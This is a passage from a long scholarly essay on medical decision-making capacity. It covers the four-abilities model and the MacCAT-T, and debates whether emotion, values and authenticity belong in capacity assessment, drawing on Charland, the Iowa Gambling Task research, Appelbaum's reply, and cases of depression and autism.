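# Emotion, Values and Authenticity in Decision-Making Capacity: What Cognitive Tests Leave Out

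## What capacity tests measure

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time well enough that others must respect it. The concept is used mainly in medicine, alongside informed consent, which requires that a doctor treat a patient only if the patient has the relevant information and freely agrees. Many Western legal systems presume that an adult has capacity unless there is good reason to think otherwise. An adult with capacity can refuse an operation that all their doctors recommend, even if the refusal is fatal. If a patient lacks capacity, someone else decides, usually a relative, and treatment may go ahead against the patient's wishes. Many authors use "competence" to mean the same thing. Some reserve that word for a judge's finding and "capacity" for a clinician's, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains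 that the distinction does not hold in practice.

An unconscious man, an infant or a person in the last stages of dementia clearly cannot decide about surgery. Capacity is harder to judge in people who have some of the mental abilities of an ordinary adult but lack others. These abilities come in degrees, but either the patient or someone else must have the final say, so clinicians need a yes-or-no answer. They can err by leaving a decision to someone who cannot really make it and who comes to harm, or by taking a decision away from someone who could have made it, which deprives that person of some control over their own life.

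Doctors sometimes treat incapable patients as capable, and capable patients as incapable. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) cites a study of 302 medical inpatients with acute conditions, of whom as many as 48% could not give valid consent. Their treating teams had identified only about a quarter of these patients. The opposite error was common when doctors took the refusal of a beneficial treatment as proof that the patient could not decide. *Constructing Competence* (Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso, 2006; first published in 1996) points out that overruling a capable patient always injures that patient's self-determination, whereas deferring to an incapable one does harm only if the decision puts the patient's welfare at risk.

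### The four abilities

The dominant account of what separates having capacity from lacking it is the four-abilities model of the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso. In *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*, Appelbaum and Grisso (1988) listed four skills that American legal standards called for. They drew the list from court decisions and statutes rather than from a philosophical theory of autonomy, and Berg and colleagues later showed which ability each court or legislature had relied on.

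Expressing a choice means reaching a decision and making it known. A patient with locked-in syndrome who cannot even blink may have a settled wish, but fails this requirement because nobody can find out what the wish is. A patient who changes her mind so often that no doctor could act on her decision also fails.

Understanding means grasping what the doctor discloses about the condition, the proposed treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. A man who cannot take in that a general anaesthetic will make him unconscious does not understand the operation, even if he remembers every other detail.

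Appreciation means accepting that the facts apply to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example adapted from a real case. A woman with dementia can repeat back that her feet are gangrenous and that her surgeons expect her to die without an amputation, but she also talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. Rosaria Candura, by contrast, accepted that she had gangrene and would probably die of it, but still refused an amputation. A Massachusetts appeals court upheld her refusal in 1978.

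Reasoning means using the facts to compare the options according to one's own preferences. A patient might say that above all he wants to stay out of hospital, agree that tablets would let him do so, and then, for no further reason, choose the treatment that requires a month on a ward. His reasoning has failed even if all his beliefs are true. A patient can also reason well but lack appreciation. Berg and colleagues describe one who refuses a treatment because he believes it would make him shrink and he does not want to become microscopically small.

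In the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, Grisso and Appelbaum tested whether these abilities are really separate. They compared patients soon after admission to hospital with people from the community who were not ill, and counted a score as impaired if it fell in the bottom 5% for the whole sample.

| Percentage with impaired scores | Understanding | Appreciation | Reasoning | At least one of these |
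|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia (75 patients) | 28.0 | 22.6 | 24.0 | 52.0 |
| Depression (92 patients) | 5.4 | 11.9 | 7.6 | 23.8 |
| Angina (82 patients) | 7.3 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 12.2 |
| Community (249 people) | 2.4 | not tested | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The percentages depend on an arbitrary cut-off, as Berg and colleagues admit, and an impaired score is not a finding of incapacity. But the scales did identify different people. A hospital that tested only understanding would have flagged 28% of the patients with schizophrenia, and one that tested all three abilities would have flagged 52%. That difference was the empirical argument for testing more than understanding. Anyone who wants to add a fifth ability could make the same argument by finding people whom tests of the existing four miss. Berg and colleagues allow that other standards may evolve, but they hold that anyone who departs from the list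 courts and legislatures already use must justify doing so.

### How a MacCAT-T interview works

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) is a structured interview for scoring the four abilities. It takes an experienced interviewer about 20 minutes, and no other instrument of its kind is more widely used. In *The MacCAT-T*, Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi (1997) tested it on 40 patients recently admitted with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 40 people without mental illness. The patients did worse overall on understanding and reasoning, although many did as well as the comparison group.

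The interviewer first tells the patient about her condition and the proposed treatment. Kato, Matsuoka and colleagues (2021), in *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, used the tool with 76 Japanese outpatients who were about to start a dementia drug. The disclosure covered the diagnosis, the shrinkage of the brain, the slow course of the disease, the drug's name, dose and effect, and side effects such as nausea. The interviewer then checks whether the patient understands this information and thinks it is true of her. Appelbaum suggests asking, for example, "What do you believe is wrong with your health now?" The interviewer next explores how the patient is thinking about the options and finally asks for a choice. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013) sets out this order. Each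 item earns 2 points for an adequate answer, 1 for a partial answer and 0 for an inadequate answer.

Mrs Lund, an invented patient, is 66, widowed and severely depressed. Her surgeons have found a bowel tumour early. They tell her that an operation would probably cure her and that without it the tumour will probably kill her within a few years. She refuses. In the interview she describes the tumour and the operation correctly but remembers only some of the risks. She agrees that she has the tumour and that surgery could cure her. She can say what surgery and refusal would each lead to, and she compares them, but only briefly. When the interviewer asks how either would affect her daily life, she says it makes no difference to her and names no effects. Her refusal follows from her explanation that she does not care what happens to her and so sees no point in an operation.

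Mr Pike, also invented, has the same tumour. He repeats every fact accurately and compares the options at length, but he is convinced that the hospital has swapped his scans with another man's and that he is healthy.

| Scale | What the interviewer rates (0–2 each) | Range | Mrs Lund | Mr Pike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Disorder; treatment; benefits and risks | 0–6 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
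| Appreciation | Accepts the disorder; accepts that treatment might help | 0–4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Reasoning | Identifies consequences; compares options; foresees effects on daily life; is logically consistent | 0–8 | 2 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 |
| Expressing a choice | States a clear choice | 0–2 | 2 | 2 |

Both sets of scores add up to 16 out of 20, so comparing totals would hide Mr Pike's zero. That is a good reason not to use totals, because a single low scale can point to incapacity by itself, as Bilanakis and colleagues note. Some researchers have proposed cut-offs, according to *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, but the manual gives neither a threshold nor a total score.

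The clinician therefore has to use judgment to turn four scores into a yes or a no. Mrs Lund's scores compare well with those of the patients with Alzheimer's disease, who averaged 3.5 on understanding, 2.7 on appreciation, 3.7 on reasoning and 1.8 on expressing a choice. The clinician also reads her notes and perhaps talks to her family. Appelbaum would have the clinician assess her at least twice, if time allows, before finding that she lacks capacity.

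Appelbaum holds that only people at the very bottom of the performance curve should lose the right to decide, but also that clinicians should set a higher standard when a choice could do serious harm. Some philosophers object that a person's ability does not depend on the stakes. A cook who gets an omelette right nine times in ten is equally good at omelettes whether making breakfast or competing for a place at chef school. Defenders of this sliding scale can agree, because on their view the stakes change only how much risk of error it is fair to let a person take.

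Mrs Lund would probably keep her right to refuse even under a strict threshold. She no longer cares whether she lives, but her scores reflect this only in the zero for daily life. Appelbaum takes much the same approach to a similar case, in which a 75-year-old woman, apparently depressed and increasingly confused, declines the amputation of a gangrenous foot. He would require a high level of performance and consider calling in a psychiatrist, but he would let her decide if she shows the four abilities.

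### Rules for any addition

It is hard to write a test that fails Mrs Lund without also failing many people who, under four widely accepted rules, ought to pass.

Inclusivity is the requirement that most adults count as having capacity most of the time. It protects people's freedom to make poor choices, which they have everywhere else in life. Many attractive proposals fail this requirement. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, for instance, wanted appreciation to include a sense of what it would feel like to live through each possible outcome. Psychologists have found that most people are bad at predicting their own future feelings, so this condition would disqualify much of the population, even though it sounds reasonable for someone facing an amputation.

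Decision relativity means judging capacity for one decision at one time, which protects whatever ability a person still has. Someone with moderate dementia may manage a simple choice but not a complicated one, or may be clear-headed at home but confused on an unfamiliar ward. A general test of orientation and mental arithmetic, such as the Mini-Mental State Examination, is therefore no longer accepted as a test of capacity, though doctors still use it for rough screening.

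Value neutrality means that nobody may lose the right to decide merely because their values or choice are unusual. The rule protects minorities from the majority's idea of a sensible life. In 1987 an Ohio court ruled on a woman with uterine cancer who refused treatment because she preferred faith healing. She also believed, wrongly, that a well-known evangelist and healer was her husband. The court let her refusal stand because it found that her faith in spiritual healing did not depend on this delusion, and that she knew she was ill and would probably die.

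Diagnostic neutrality is the rule that a diagnosis alone never shows lack of capacity. It protects people with mental illnesses and cognitive impairments, whom doctors once treated as unable to decide anything. The MacArthur figures support the rule. On each scale, more than 70% of the patients with schizophrenia scored outside the impaired range, even though they had only just entered hospital.

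### Three questions in one

Arguments about capacity often go wrong because people are answering different questions. They may be asking what capacity is or why we distinguish people who have it from those who don't, which abilities it requires, or whether a particular instrument detects those abilities. If a psychiatrist interviews Mrs Lund with the MacCAT-T and reports that she has capacity, a colleague could disagree for any of these reasons. He may doubt that the tool measures the four abilities accurately, accept the scores but deny that four abilities are enough, or have a different idea of what a finding of capacity should guarantee.

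Researchers have studied the MacCAT-T closely and mostly agree that it measures the four abilities well, but this doesn't show that capacity requires only those four. Most research on depression and capacity has the same limit. After the first MacArthur study, all but one of the empirical studies covered in the systematic review *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* used the MacArthur tools and the four-abilities model. When such studies report that most depressed patients have capacity, this means that most have the four abilities. Someone who thinks capacity requires more can accept that result.

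Whether a decision made with capacity must also be autonomous is an open question. The four-abilities model does not rest on a theory of autonomy, and most philosophical theories of autonomy are so demanding that many everyday decisions would fail to meet them. Critics who argue that a patient lacks capacity because the choice is not truly the patient's own, and so not autonomous, therefore need to explain why capacity requires autonomy.

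### What critics say is missing

The complaints concern emotion, values and authenticity. Emotion covers feelings, moods and lasting emotional outlooks such as depression. Values are what a person cares about and how they rank it. A value or desire is authentic if it is the person's own, though theories differ on what that takes. The MacCAT-T has no scale for any of the three, and clinicians who work with the model run into this gap. Norway made lack of capacity a condition for most involuntary psychiatric care in 2017, and official guidance recommended using the four abilities to assess it. *Assessing decision-making capacity in clinical practice in Norway* (Jorem, Førde and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 44 clinicians and lawyers about the results. They found patients with mania, substance misuse or severe eating disorders particularly hard to assess. One interviewee warned that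 patients with mania or eating disorders are often judged capable if the assessor takes what they say at face value.

On procedural accounts, capacity depends only on how a person reached a decision, while on substantive accounts it also depends on the content of the values or reasons behind it. The four-abilities model is procedural, and most clinicians think it must be in order to stay neutral about values. The standard case against procedural accounts is a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of terror, although it has helped her before and nothing else has worked. Her decision fits what she now cares about most, so on a procedural account there is nothing wrong with it. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert would still find her incapable, because most reasonable people would judge the choice irrational. Their critics reply with the case of the dialysis patient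 who would rather die than continue treatment. Reasonable people disagree about how much suffering is too much, so a test that relied on their judgment would impose the majority's answer.

Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2016), in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, sorted the critics' arguments along these two lines.

| | Procedural arguments | Substantive arguments |
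|---|---|---|
| Emotion | The patient ignores her feelings, or they swamp her thinking; she decides in a style foreign to her; a mood replaces her usual preferences | Feeling cuts her beliefs off from the evidence; her reason for choosing is itself a suspect feeling, such as worthlessness |
| Values | The patient has no settled values to weigh options by; her values keep changing; they come from an illness | Her values are too irrational to serve as reasons; she gives facts the wrong weight; her values deny her own worth as a person |

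Some of their examples show how much the cells differ. The procedural arguments about values apply to a man with advanced dementia who can show pleasure and aversion but no longer has any idea of what he wants from life, and to a cancer patient who swings between wanting to prolong life and wanting to die in peace. A man who turns down two weeks in hospital because he will not leave his house plants has stable values and acts on them, so anyone who doubts his capacity has to hold that plants are not a good enough reason.

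Authenticity has no row of its own. It appears on the procedural side under both headings, where the concern is a mood that displaces a person's real preferences or a value that an illness has produced. This placement is questionable, because it is hard to see how anyone could tell which of a patient's values come from an illness without considering their content.

A single case can also fit more than one category. Hermann and colleagues imagine a patient who wants a treatment and knows its benefits, but panics at the sight of the needle. His fear can be described in three ways, and the assessor must look for something different in each. If it overwhelms his thinking, the existing scales for understanding and reasoning may already detect the problem, provided the interview takes place with the needle in view. If it makes him refuse what he wants on reflection, the assessor must find out what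 he wants when he is calm. If it is too irrational to count as a reason for refusing, the assessor needs a view on which fears are reasonable, and an interview with the patient cannot supply one.

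## When a person decides without feeling

A patient who panics at a needle has too much feeling, but the philosopher Louis Charland argued that too little can be just as serious. In two papers from 1998, *Is Mr. Spock Mentally Competent?* and *Appreciation and Emotion*, he claimed that nobody can have decision-making capacity without emotion. Mr. Spock, the *Star Trek* officer who tries to live by logic, would presumably get full marks on the MacCAT-T, but in Charland's view, tests of thinking alone leave out something every decision needs.

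### Charland's argument

Charland begins with the kind of thinking that consent requires, which philosophers call practical reasoning. Unlike a pathologist looking at a biopsy, who wants to know what is true, a patient deciding about an operation wants to know what to do, and facts alone cannot settle that. Suppose an operation would probably cure a singer's throat cancer but might cause her to lose her voice. She can know both probabilities exactly and still have no reason to choose either way until she knows how much she would mind losing her voice. She needs values to weigh risks against benefits or to prefer one option to another.

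He then connects values to emotion. Charland sided with later theorists who hold that emotions represent things as being a certain way, so that fearing a dog partly means seeing it as dangerous. On an older view, fear is a bare sensation, like an itch, and carries no information about the world. If the later theorists are right, people find out what matters to them largely through what they feel. In the 2008 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on capacity, Charland describes emotions as carrying a person's core values and points out that patients mostly accept or refuse treatment out of hope, despair, anger, fear or joy.

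He concludes that a creature with no emotions would lack capacity. Such a creature would care about nothing and so would have no basis for making decisions, as the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains his point. The creature might predict the results of surgery and of refusal perfectly, but neither result would be better for it than the other.

*Appreciation and Emotion* applies this reasoning to the MacArthur study. Charland thought the study's notion of appreciation demanded too little, because patients must accept the facts about themselves and those facts must also mean something to them. Buchanan and Brock make a similar but overly strict demand, that patients sense what each outcome would feel like. The core of Charland's argument requires less. A man who dreads going blind has a reason to protect his sight, even if he is quite wrong about how unhappy blindness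 would make him. Nearly everyone cares about something in this way, so requiring patients to care would not break the rule of inclusivity.

Charland also built on the work of the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman, who held that a patient has capacity if she can give recognizable reasons for her choice. Charland counted emotions among those reasons. This protects patients, because dread then counts as a reason for refusing an operation and not merely as a symptom. But the requirement to have emotions gives doctors a new ground for overruling patients. One can accept that feelings are reasons without accepting that a patient who lacks feelings should lose the right to decide.

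Even if the argument is sound, it does not yet justify a new test. A patient must be awake to make a decision, but the MacCAT-T has no scale for wakefulness, because anyone who can do the interview is awake. Similarly, anyone who can complete the interview may also have enough feeling to decide. To show otherwise, Charland needed real people who had lost enough emotion to ruin their decisions but had kept the intellect that existing tests measure. He found them in the work of the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa.

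### The Iowa patients and the four decks

Damasio's patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes a typical case, a man called E.V.R. He had a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires working out an unstated rule and noticing when it changes. His memory was intact and he was not impulsive. He solved social problems and ethical dilemmas described to him about as well as healthy people did. In his own life, however, he often decided against his best interests and did not learn from the results.

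No laboratory test could detect what was wrong with E.V.R., so the researchers invented one, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. The player gets a $2,000 loan in play money and sits in front of four decks of cards. He turns over one card at a time from any deck and tries to make as much profit as he can. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty, and he cannot predict which. The game stops after 100 cards, which he does not know in advance.

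| Deck | Win per card | Won in ten cards | Lost in ten cards | Net result | Pattern of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 | Frequent, smaller |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 | Rare, larger |
| C | $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 | Frequent, smaller |
| D | $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 | Rare, larger |

The decks that pay more on each card are therefore the ones to avoid. A player who draws forty cards from A and B ends up about $1,000 down, while forty from C and D leave him about $1,000 up. Nobody can calculate these net results exactly during play. The researchers asked some healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and even they could not. Players have to form a rough sense of which decks are risky, much as people do with jobs or business partners.

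Bechara and colleagues compared 44 healthy people with E.V.R. and six similar patients. They also tested nine people with damage to other parts of the brain, several of whom had poor memories, to check that brain damage of any kind was not the cause. The healthy players tried all four decks, at first kept returning to A and B, and then gradually moved to C and D. The nine with damage elsewhere did the same. E.V.R. and the patients like him began in the same way but kept returning to A and B, the bad decks. E.V.R. played again a month later, the day after that and six months later, and never improved, whereas healthy players did better with repetition.

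The researchers chose patients who had the relevant damage and were already known to make bad decisions. Their results show that the task can pick out such people, but not how many people with this damage decide badly.

The patients might have kept going back because they craved the larger wins or did not mind the losses. To test this, the researchers reversed the game so that the penalties came at once and the rewards later. The immediate penalties now influenced the patients more than the delayed rewards did, which fits neither explanation. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future, whether good or bad. This insensitivity could arise in at least two ways. The patients might fail to hold future outcomes in mind long enough to reason about them, or they might picture those outcomes clearly but attach no value to them. Only the second explanation gives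 emotion a central role.

### Somatic markers

Damasio's version of that second explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When an action turns out badly, the person has an emotional reaction that includes bodily changes, such as a racing heart or sweating. The brain learns to connect this bodily state with the prospect of similar outcomes. The next time the person considers such an action, the state returns as a warning, or as an incentive if earlier outcomes were good. The person may notice it as a gut feeling or not notice it at all, and sometimes the brain only simulates it. On this hypothesis, E.V.R. can foresee that a plan will fail but gets no warning that would deter him.

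Sweating makes the skin conduct electricity better, so researchers can look for markers by measuring skin conductance just before each choice. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared 7 patients with prefrontal damage to 12 controls and found that the patients lacked a rise in skin conductance before their choices. For *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the Iowa group took these measurements and also interrupted the game after 20 cards, and after every ten from then on, to ask players what they knew about it and how they felt about it.

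Healthy players began to sweat before choosing from the bad decks, and to prefer the good ones, while they still reported no idea which was which. On average, they had a hunch about the decks by around the 50th card and a confident grasp of them by around the 80th. Some never became confident and still played well. The patients reacted to wins and losses but never began to sweat before choosing. Several worked out which decks were bad and kept choosing from them.

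Those patients matter most to the argument about capacity. Someone who knows that a deck loses money and can say so, but draws from it anyway, has a problem that questions about his knowledge will not reveal.

### The challenge from Maia and McClelland

The healthy players' side of the 1997 result soon ran into trouble. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than the two open-ended questions drew out of them. People may keep quiet about an idea they still consider tentative. So Maia and McClelland gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, said which they would choose if they had to stick to one, and estimated what it won on an average card, how many losses it gave in ten cards and how large a typical loss was. From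 the last three answers the researchers could calculate the result that a player ought to expect:

expected result per card = average win − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

A player who understood deck A perfectly would say that each card wins $100 and that five in ten also lose an average of $250, which gives 100 − 0.5 × 250, or an average loss of $25 a card.

Maia and McClelland also changed what counted as playing well, judging each choice by the results the player had seen so far. The order of the cards is fixed, and the $100 decks are ahead early in the game, so a player who prefers them at that point is following the evidence.

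By the first interruption, after 20 cards, most of the students could identify one of the best decks. Nearly everyone who was playing well could also give figures that justified their choices. One exception was playing more or less at random, and another had described the decks accurately in words. If anything, the students knew the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. The group that answered the original questions reproduced the significant findings of 1997, so the new questions probably explain the different results. Maia and McClelland added that even in 1997, the evidence that people played well before they had any hunch was not statistically significant.

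Maia and McClelland's experiment undermines the claim that unconscious feelings guide healthy players before conscious knowledge does. It does not challenge the patients' results, because they tested no patients and did not measure skin conductance. They suggested another explanation for those results. The bad decks are more profitable at first, so a player has to unlearn an early preference, and some people with this damage find it hard to reverse what they have learned.

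Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that reversing a preference itself depends on an emotional signal to stop. This makes their hypothesis very hard to refute, because it incorporates the rival explanation without predicting anything different. Their better reply was that many of these patients do excellently on the card sorting test, which also requires them to give up a rule that used to work. They insisted that the hypothesis had always concerned an emotional signal, not unconscious knowledge. On their account, this signal helps people act on what they know, whether or not they are aware of it.

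Later research has weakened the case for the bodily part of the theory. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, pooled 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between skin conductance before a choice and success at the task. Differences in sweating would account for only about 5% of the differences in performance, and few of the studies they reviewed reported following standard procedures. A 2023 experiment, *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, used a choice task whose odds changed during play, and several tests of the skin data failed to support the hypothesis. The paper also describes work by Fernie and Tunney, whose participants played the original game well although their skin conductance never differed between good and bad decks.

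Reviewers still disagree about the somatic marker hypothesis. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (2015) lists the main doubts, including whether the emotion comes before or after the choice, but notes that defenders can point to evidence from outside the gambling task. Of two reviews from 2025, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* presents the hypothesis alongside a cognitive account, while *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* dismisses the hypothesis as a weakened form of the nineteenth-century James–Lange theory, according to which emotional feelings come from sensing changes in one's own body.

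Charland's argument does not depend on bodily responses such as sweating palms. If the brain can attach value to an outcome without involving the body, a person could still lose that ability and decide badly as a result. But his argument does require that the patients' trouble comes from a loss of emotion, and the gambling task alone cannot establish this. Bechara and colleagues accepted in 2005 that people with damage to a different frontal region, which supports working memory, also do badly at the task.

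### From card games to consent

Neither the 1994 nor the 1997 experiment asked anyone about medical treatment, and the task differs from consent in two important ways. Players have to discover the odds by trial and error, whereas a surgeon tells the patient about the risks at the start. The closest equivalent would be to tell players before the first card that decks A and B lose money. The patients who worked this out and still chose badly come nearest to that situation, but they faced the temptation of an immediate $100 repeatedly, while a patient usually agrees to an operation once.

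The comparison works better for treatment that a patient has to keep up. If E.V.R. developed diabetes, he might explain in the clinic why he needs insulin and a careful diet, and agree to both, but then do whatever is easiest at each moment at home. His good answers to hypothetical dilemmas suggest that he would pass a MacCAT-T interview, which also asks people to talk through a choice. Yet that result would not obviously be wrong. Arguably, he decided well and then failed to carry out his decision, in which case he needs help sticking to it more than he needs someone to decide for him.

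These patients are also a poor match for Mr. Spock. They responded physically to winning and losing, and after a heavy loss they avoided that deck for a while, but they lacked a particular kind of feeling before making a choice. Their cases therefore cannot confirm Charland's claim about a creature without any emotion. Nor can we use that claim to determine how much emotion a real person can lose before losing capacity too.

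Losing some feeling does not always make decisions worse. According to Bechara and colleagues, patients with this damage do better than healthy people at some tasks, because healthy people's emotions mislead them. A patient who feels no dread when a surgeon mentions a one-in-a-thousand risk may weigh it more sensibly than most of us. Because capacity is specific to each decision, an assessor would have to show that the missing feeling matters to this patient's choice about this treatment.

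The gambling task results are a reason to run a more direct study, but they can't replace one. Researchers could give the MacCAT-T to people with ventromedial damage who face real treatment decisions, then follow them to see whether those who pass choose against their own aims. If many did, Charland would have the kind of evidence that Grisso and Appelbaum used to show that a test of understanding alone was not enough.

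Criminal trials may offer a closer parallel than medicine. A defendant must be fit to make a series of decisions with a great deal personally at risk. In *Emotional Competence, "Rational Understanding," and the Criminal Defendant* (2006), Maroney argued that brain damage and severe mood disorders can each disrupt the emotional side of those decisions, and that forensic tests, which are mainly cognitive, do not adequately address either.

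### Appelbaum's reply

Appelbaum (1998) answered Charland in *Ought we to require emotional capacity as part of decisional competence?*, published in the same journal issue as *Appreciation and Emotion*. He argues that liberal societies let people make harmful choices, such as smoking or refusing life-saving care, partly because choosing for oneself is valuable and partly because people usually know best what is good for them. He considers declaring someone incapable the most profound infringement of a citizen's rights, so he wants narrow criteria for incapacity.

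Charland had accused the standard model of a "pernicious cognitive bias", but Appelbaum thought that Charland's own argument might share it. Charland defends emotion as cognitive because it represents the world, informs us about our values and supplies reasons. But if emotion matters because it is informative, a patient who got the same information in another way should be able to decide just as well. A man who no longer feels fear might remember that he has always hated hospitals, and count this against a long admission. The existing scales for appreciation and reasoning would then cover everything that matters.

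Charland could answer that information about one's own values differs from other information. If the man remembers hating hospitals but no longer minds them, the memory gives him no reason to stay out of one. He has to care now, at least about being true to the person he was. I think this answer shows that capacity requires some caring, but it does little to support requiring particular emotions or strong ones.

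Appelbaum thought there might be a stronger case for the idea, based on the ways emotions help people process information. That case would rest on evidence that people who lack certain feelings handle information worse, rather than on a theory of what emotions are. Despite their problems, the Iowa experiments provide this kind of evidence.

Appelbaum, however, wants proof that adding emotional abilities to the list would be feasible and useful before anyone does so. For it to be feasible, clinicians would need to recognize reliably when an emotional ability is missing. The gambling task is unsuitable because people fail it for reasons unrelated to emotion, and healthy students often play worse than they know how to. Ordinary observation can also mislead. Hermann and colleagues point out that a patient who can no longer remember events in her own life may seem unmoved by a diagnosis because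 she cannot think about her personal future, which is a cognitive problem. To be useful, the new requirement would have to identify people whom the existing tests miss and who should not have the final say. Charland's argument included no scale of emotional ability, though researchers have since tried to build some.

Appelbaum is right to put the burden of proof on those who would add emotion to the criteria for capacity, because a mistaken addition would take away people's rights. But this caution applies only to making emotion a condition of capacity, so it gives clinicians no reason to avoid the subject. Charland complained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that assessors seldom ask patients why they want what they want. A doctor can ask this without failing patients for having the wrong emotional tone.

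### People who have always been unemotional

In 2011 Mackenzie and Watts raised a different objection to an emotion requirement. They agreed that standard tests neglect the emotional side of decisions, but worried about the requirement's effect on people with unusual emotions who are perfectly able to decide. Their main example is autistic people. An assessor who expects tears or visible worry after a cancer diagnosis may mistake an autistic patient's calm for indifference and find her incapable. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as a serious concern, since a change that protected some depressed patients might deprive many neurodivergent people of their freedom.

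The danger grows as the requirement demands more of patients. Hermann and colleagues quote one version that would require patients to attend to their emotions, recognize them as relevant, remember how they relate to past and preferred states of affairs, and judge whether acting on them would promote their own well-being. Many people who are not autistic rarely do anything like this.

Mackenzie and Watts thought that an unemotional way of deciding deserves respect if it is typical of the person. Other writers whom Hermann and colleagues discuss apply the same standard. They imagine a patient whose doctor has known her for years as someone who goes by intuition. If she one day becomes distant and calculating, and cannot draw on her feelings at all, the change is a reason to question her capacity. A doctor has no such reason to question the capacity of a man who has always been this way, and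 overruling him for it would fail to respect him as an individual.

If people are compared with their own usual way of deciding, an autistic woman keeps her right to decide, while E.V.R.'s capacity might be questioned if his brain damage had changed how he decides. This standard needs no special exemption for autism, which is an advantage because an exemption would help only people with a diagnosis. But an emergency doctor who has never met the patient has nothing to compare her with. People also have good reasons to change. A woman who has always trusted her instincts may set her feelings aside and study the survival figures when she learns that she has cancer. And if a brain injury leaves a man cold and he lives that way for 20 years, coldness has presumably become his usual style, even if his decisions are as bad as ever. A sudden change therefore gives a doctor good reason to ask more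 questions, but not to take the decision away.

The yardstick also conflicts with Charland's conclusion, as Hermann and colleagues recognize. If capacity requires a minimum of emotion, someone who has always fallen below it has never had capacity, even though having little emotion is typical of them. If lifelong unemotional people do have capacity, the minimum must be very low or must concern something other than what most people would call emotion.

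The most plausible solution is to separate caring about an outcome from showing or strongly feeling an emotion about it. Suppose that Ms Orr, an invented autistic woman, has the same tumour as Mrs Lund. She discusses it in a level voice and doesn't seem upset. She wants the operation because she is cataloguing the moths in her county and needs another six summers to finish. Her priorities clearly give her a basis for choosing, which is the role Charland assigned to emotion, and an assessor can find out about them without judging her tone or face. A clinician would still have to avoid demanding a fluent explanation, since some people who care deeply find it hard to put into words. But if asked, Ms Orr could say what she stood to lose, whereas Mrs Lund would say that it makes no difference to her.

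## When feeling distorts the weighing

Mrs Lund's answer doesn't necessarily mean that she feels nothing, because severe depression can cause intense suffering and still leave a person not caring what happens to her. Critics of the four-abilities model argue that such a state can undermine a decision without affecting the patient's grasp of the facts. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes the case of John Smith, who had severe depression and a progressive but treatable respiratory failure. He refused medical treatment, and nobody tried to treat his depression before he died.

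Doctors can easily miss the problem, because a gravely ill patient who wants to stop treatment often sounds reasonable. Appelbaum and Roth warned in 1982 that a doctor may feel a depressed patient is thinking "just the way I would think if it happened to me".

Rough numbers make it easier to see where a feeling could interfere. Suppose a woman with depression is considering electroconvulsive therapy. When well, she would value recovery at 10 points and count the unpleasantness of the treatment as 3 points against it. She thinks the treatment has a 60% chance of working. Recovery contributes 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, twice the points against, so she would accept. Real patients do not calculate like this, but they do have to consider how much they want something, what they would have to put up with and how likely it is to work, and depression could alter any of these judgments.

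### Indifference to one's own welfare

In 1997 the bioethicist Carl Elliott asked whether severely depressed people can consent to medical research. A volunteer might understand that an experimental drug could damage his liver, accept that this could happen to him, and sign the form because he does not mind. In Elliott's view, this man appreciates the risk but does not care about it. Because he no longer values any outcome, learning that a treatment is safer or more effective cannot change his mind.

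Elliott thought that a person has capacity only if others can hold him accountable for the decision. This requires that the choice be authentic, in that it reflects who he really is, and that he have at least a minimal concern for his own welfare. Requiring this concern is plausible even to someone who rejects the demand for authenticity. Appelbaum points out that people usually know best what is good for them, but that is no reason to trust the decision of someone who has stopped caring how things go for him.

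It is hard to say how much concern for themselves people need in order to have capacity. Low self-esteem is common and does not by itself take away capacity. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* finds it unclear how the lack of self-concern Elliott describes differs from this. *Protecting subjects and fostering research. Striking the proper balance* objects that Elliott sometimes seems to neglect the range from mild to severe depression.

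Concern for one's own welfare may also be the wrong thing to require. A mother who gives a kidney to her son may hardly think of herself, but she is not indifferent to the result. Mrs Lund would be in a similar position if she refused surgery so she could spend the time nursing her sister. It would be fairer to ask whether a patient cares about anything the decision affects, so that only complete indifference would count against her.

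### Changed weights

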